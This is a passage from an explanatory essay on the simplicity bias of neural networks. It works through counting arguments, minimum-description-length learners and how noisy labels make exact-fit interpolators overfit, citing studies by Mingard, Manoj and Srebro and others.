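Even if every simple function were as probable as the cap allows, a random network could still usually compute a complex function, because there are far more complex functions than simple ones. Suppose each of the 128 entries in a list is independently 1 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise. The all-zero list is the most likely single list, about 2 × 10¹⁵ times as likely as any particular list with 32 ones. But there are about 1.5 × 10³⁰ lists with 32 ones, so a draw has a 1 in 12 chance of containing 32 ones and only a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being all zeros.

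Functions behave in the same way. The number of functions with complexity K grows like 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), where α is the strength of the bias, their combined probability is proportional to 2^((1−α)K), which rises with K if α is below 1 and stays constant if α is exactly 1.

The table shows this for an idealised network with 128 possible inputs and complexities from 1 to 128. The last column is for a true function with a complexity of 21 and training data made up of 64 of its outputs, all correct. It compares the true function's probability with that of all the functions that fit the 64 labels by luck, taking the chance of a lucky fit to be 2⁻⁶⁴. The comparison leaves out functions that agree with the true one almost everywhere, although these also predict well.

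| Strength of the bias, α | Simplest function compared with one of the most complex | Random draws with complexity above 64 | True function against lucky fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | equally likely | almost all | 1 to 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| 0.5 | 10¹⁹ times as likely | almost all | 1 to 2,500 |
| 0.9 | 3 × 10³⁴ times as likely | 99% | 7 × 10⁸ to 1 |
| 1 | 2 × 10³⁸ times as likely | 50% | 10¹¹ to 1 |

At α = 0.5, each simple function is far more probable than a complex one, but not by enough for the network to find the true function. At α = 0.9, a random network still almost always computes something complex, yet 64 correct labels are enough to identify the true function. The counting objection therefore holds for untrained networks, but it does not show whether a network that has to fit data will find the true function.

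Mingard, Rees and colleagues measured the strength of the bias on the seven-input problem in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). They used networks with tanh activations, in which the bias weakens as the random starting weights become more spread out. With a small spread, 100 million random draws were distributed almost evenly over the levels of complexity, as at α = 1. With a spread eight times larger, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but nearly all draws produced complex functions.

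They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 outputs and tested them on the other 64. The network with the weaker bias made many more errors when the true function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. A learner with no bias did no better than chance.

Training might also favour different functions from random drawing. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this by training between 10,000 and a million networks in each experiment until they fitted every training label. They compared how often each classification of a set of test examples occurred among these networks with an estimate of how often it would occur among random networks that fit the same training data. The two frequencies were similar for several kinds of network and training algorithm, on images, film reviews and radar signals. Smaller differences remained,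 which depended on settings such as the batch size.

Together, these experiments are good evidence that networks tend to find a simple true function when trained on correct labels. The 2020 comparison assumes that the training labels contain no noise.

### What an exact fit rules out

Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and each label flips with probability 0.1. The true function disagrees with about 100 of the labels, and the chance that it fits them all is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. If we keep only the functions that fit every label, the true function's probability falls to zero, even if random parameters would have produced it 99 times out of 100.

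The functions that remain have to reproduce the flips, so describing one takes about 469 more bits (0.469 per label) than describing the true function. With a = 1, the cap on such a function's probability is therefore lower than the cap for the true function by a factor of 2⁴⁶⁹, or about 10¹⁴¹.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) gives the expected number of random networks drawn until one fits the data as 1 divided by the probability that a single draw fits. This number can be manageable if the true function is simple, but not if the labels are noisy. There are about 2⁴⁶⁹ typical patterns of flipped labels, and the probabilities of fitting each of them add up to at most 1. Fitting a typical pattern therefore takes at least about 10¹⁴¹ draws.

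The exact-fit requirement, not the preference for simplicity, excludes the true function. Consider a learner with the same preference that accounts for the 10 percent of labels that are wrong. It weights each function by its initial probability times the probability of the observed labels if that function were true. The observed labels have a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁶⁹ under the true function and 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2⁻¹⁵², under an interpolator, but the interpolator's initial probability is lower by a factor of about 2⁴⁶⁹. The learner therefore gives the true function about 2¹⁵², or 6 × 10⁴⁵, times the interpolator's weight.

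A learner that doesn't know the noise level can instead minimise the sum of two lengths: the description of a function, multiplied by a weight λ, and the list of its errors on the training data. *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification* (2025) analyses this rule. At λ = 1, the total is the same whether the 469 bits are in the function or in the list of errors, so the rule doesn't favour leaving the noise unfitted, and it overfits. The right weight is about the square root of the sample size, which is 32 for 1,000 examples. Each bit in the function then counts as much as 32 bits in the list, so leaving the noise unfitted gives a much smaller total.

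### The shortest program that fits noisy labels

If a learner insists on an exact fit, it could still choose the interpolator with the shortest description. Whether this one predicts well depends on how it stores the noise. With 1,000 examples, a program can do this in at least two ways:

- **A list of exceptions.** The program computes the true function but gives the opposite answer for 100 listed inputs. It has to recognise those inputs, and telling 1,000 random inputs apart takes about 20 bits each, so the list takes about 2,000 bits. New inputs almost never match an entry, so the program is almost always right.
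- **A random-looking rule.** The program computes the true function and then reverses the answer wherever a fixed but random-looking rule tells it to, which is for 10 percent of inputs. About one such rule in 2⁴⁶⁹ reverses exactly the right training labels. Specifying that rule takes about 469 bits. It also reverses 10 percent of the answers at new inputs, where there is no reason to do so.

The shorter program predicts worse. Its error on new noisy labels is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, while the Bayes risk is 0.10.

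Manoj and Srebro (2023), in *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*, proved that this happens in general. If labels flip independently with probability p, the error of the shortest program that fits the data tends to 2p(1 − p). Overfitting is therefore tempered, and the excess risk is the same as for the nearest-neighbour rule. If the true function has a 1,000-bit description and there are a million examples, the error should be within about 0.01 of this limit, ignoring constants. The error of the smallest neural networks that fit the data, discussed earlier, has the same limit for a similar reason.

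The proof for those networks works by counting bits. If the program disagreed with the true function at a clearly different rate on new inputs than on training inputs, it would contain information about which inputs were in the sample, and the shortest program has almost no spare bits to hold that information.

By the earlier formula, an interpolator that disagrees with the true function on 1 percent of new inputs needs at least 677 bits to describe the flips, 208 more than the minimum. At a = 1, the extra 208 bits lower the cap on its probability by a factor of about 10⁶³. A preference for short descriptions therefore disfavors the interpolators that predict best.

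The exact limit of 2p(1 − p) depends on the flips being independent of the input. In the earlier example where only half the inputs have noisy labels, the error of the shortest program tends to 0.16, as it does for the nearest-neighbour rule. For arbitrary noise with a Bayes risk of 0.10, Manoj and Srebro proved only an upper bound of 0.28, the same as for the smallest networks. They did not know whether any kind of noise pushes the error above 0.18.

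Preferring short descriptions does lead to the truth if the learner is allowed to make errors on the training data. The standard rule balances training error against description length. In the case with a million examples, its error is at most about 0.11, and it approaches the Bayes risk of 0.10 as the data grow. This holds if some program computes the true function.

Nobody could run the shortest-program rule, because no algorithm can find the shortest program in general. Even the short program in the proof searches through an astronomically large set of functions each time it makes a prediction. Manoj and Srebro expect the same result for other kinds of preference, as long as they assign random-looking rules a complexity only slightly above the number of bits needed to tell them apart. The spiky-smooth kernel described earlier does not have this property, because it penalizes narrow exceptions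 only lightly, and it can converge to the truth.

There is less evidence for ordinary networks trained on noisy labels. In the 2025 study, Mingard and colleagues also trained networks on 1,000 handwritten digits with 0, 25 or 50 percent of the labels corrupted. The more strongly biased networks predicted better on clean labels, but their advantage shrank as the corruption increased. The 2020 comparison did not test whether trained networks resemble random ones on noisy labels, as they do on clean ones. If they do, their errors should settle near 2p(1 − p), as Nakkiran and Bansal's experiments with mislabelled photographs suggest.
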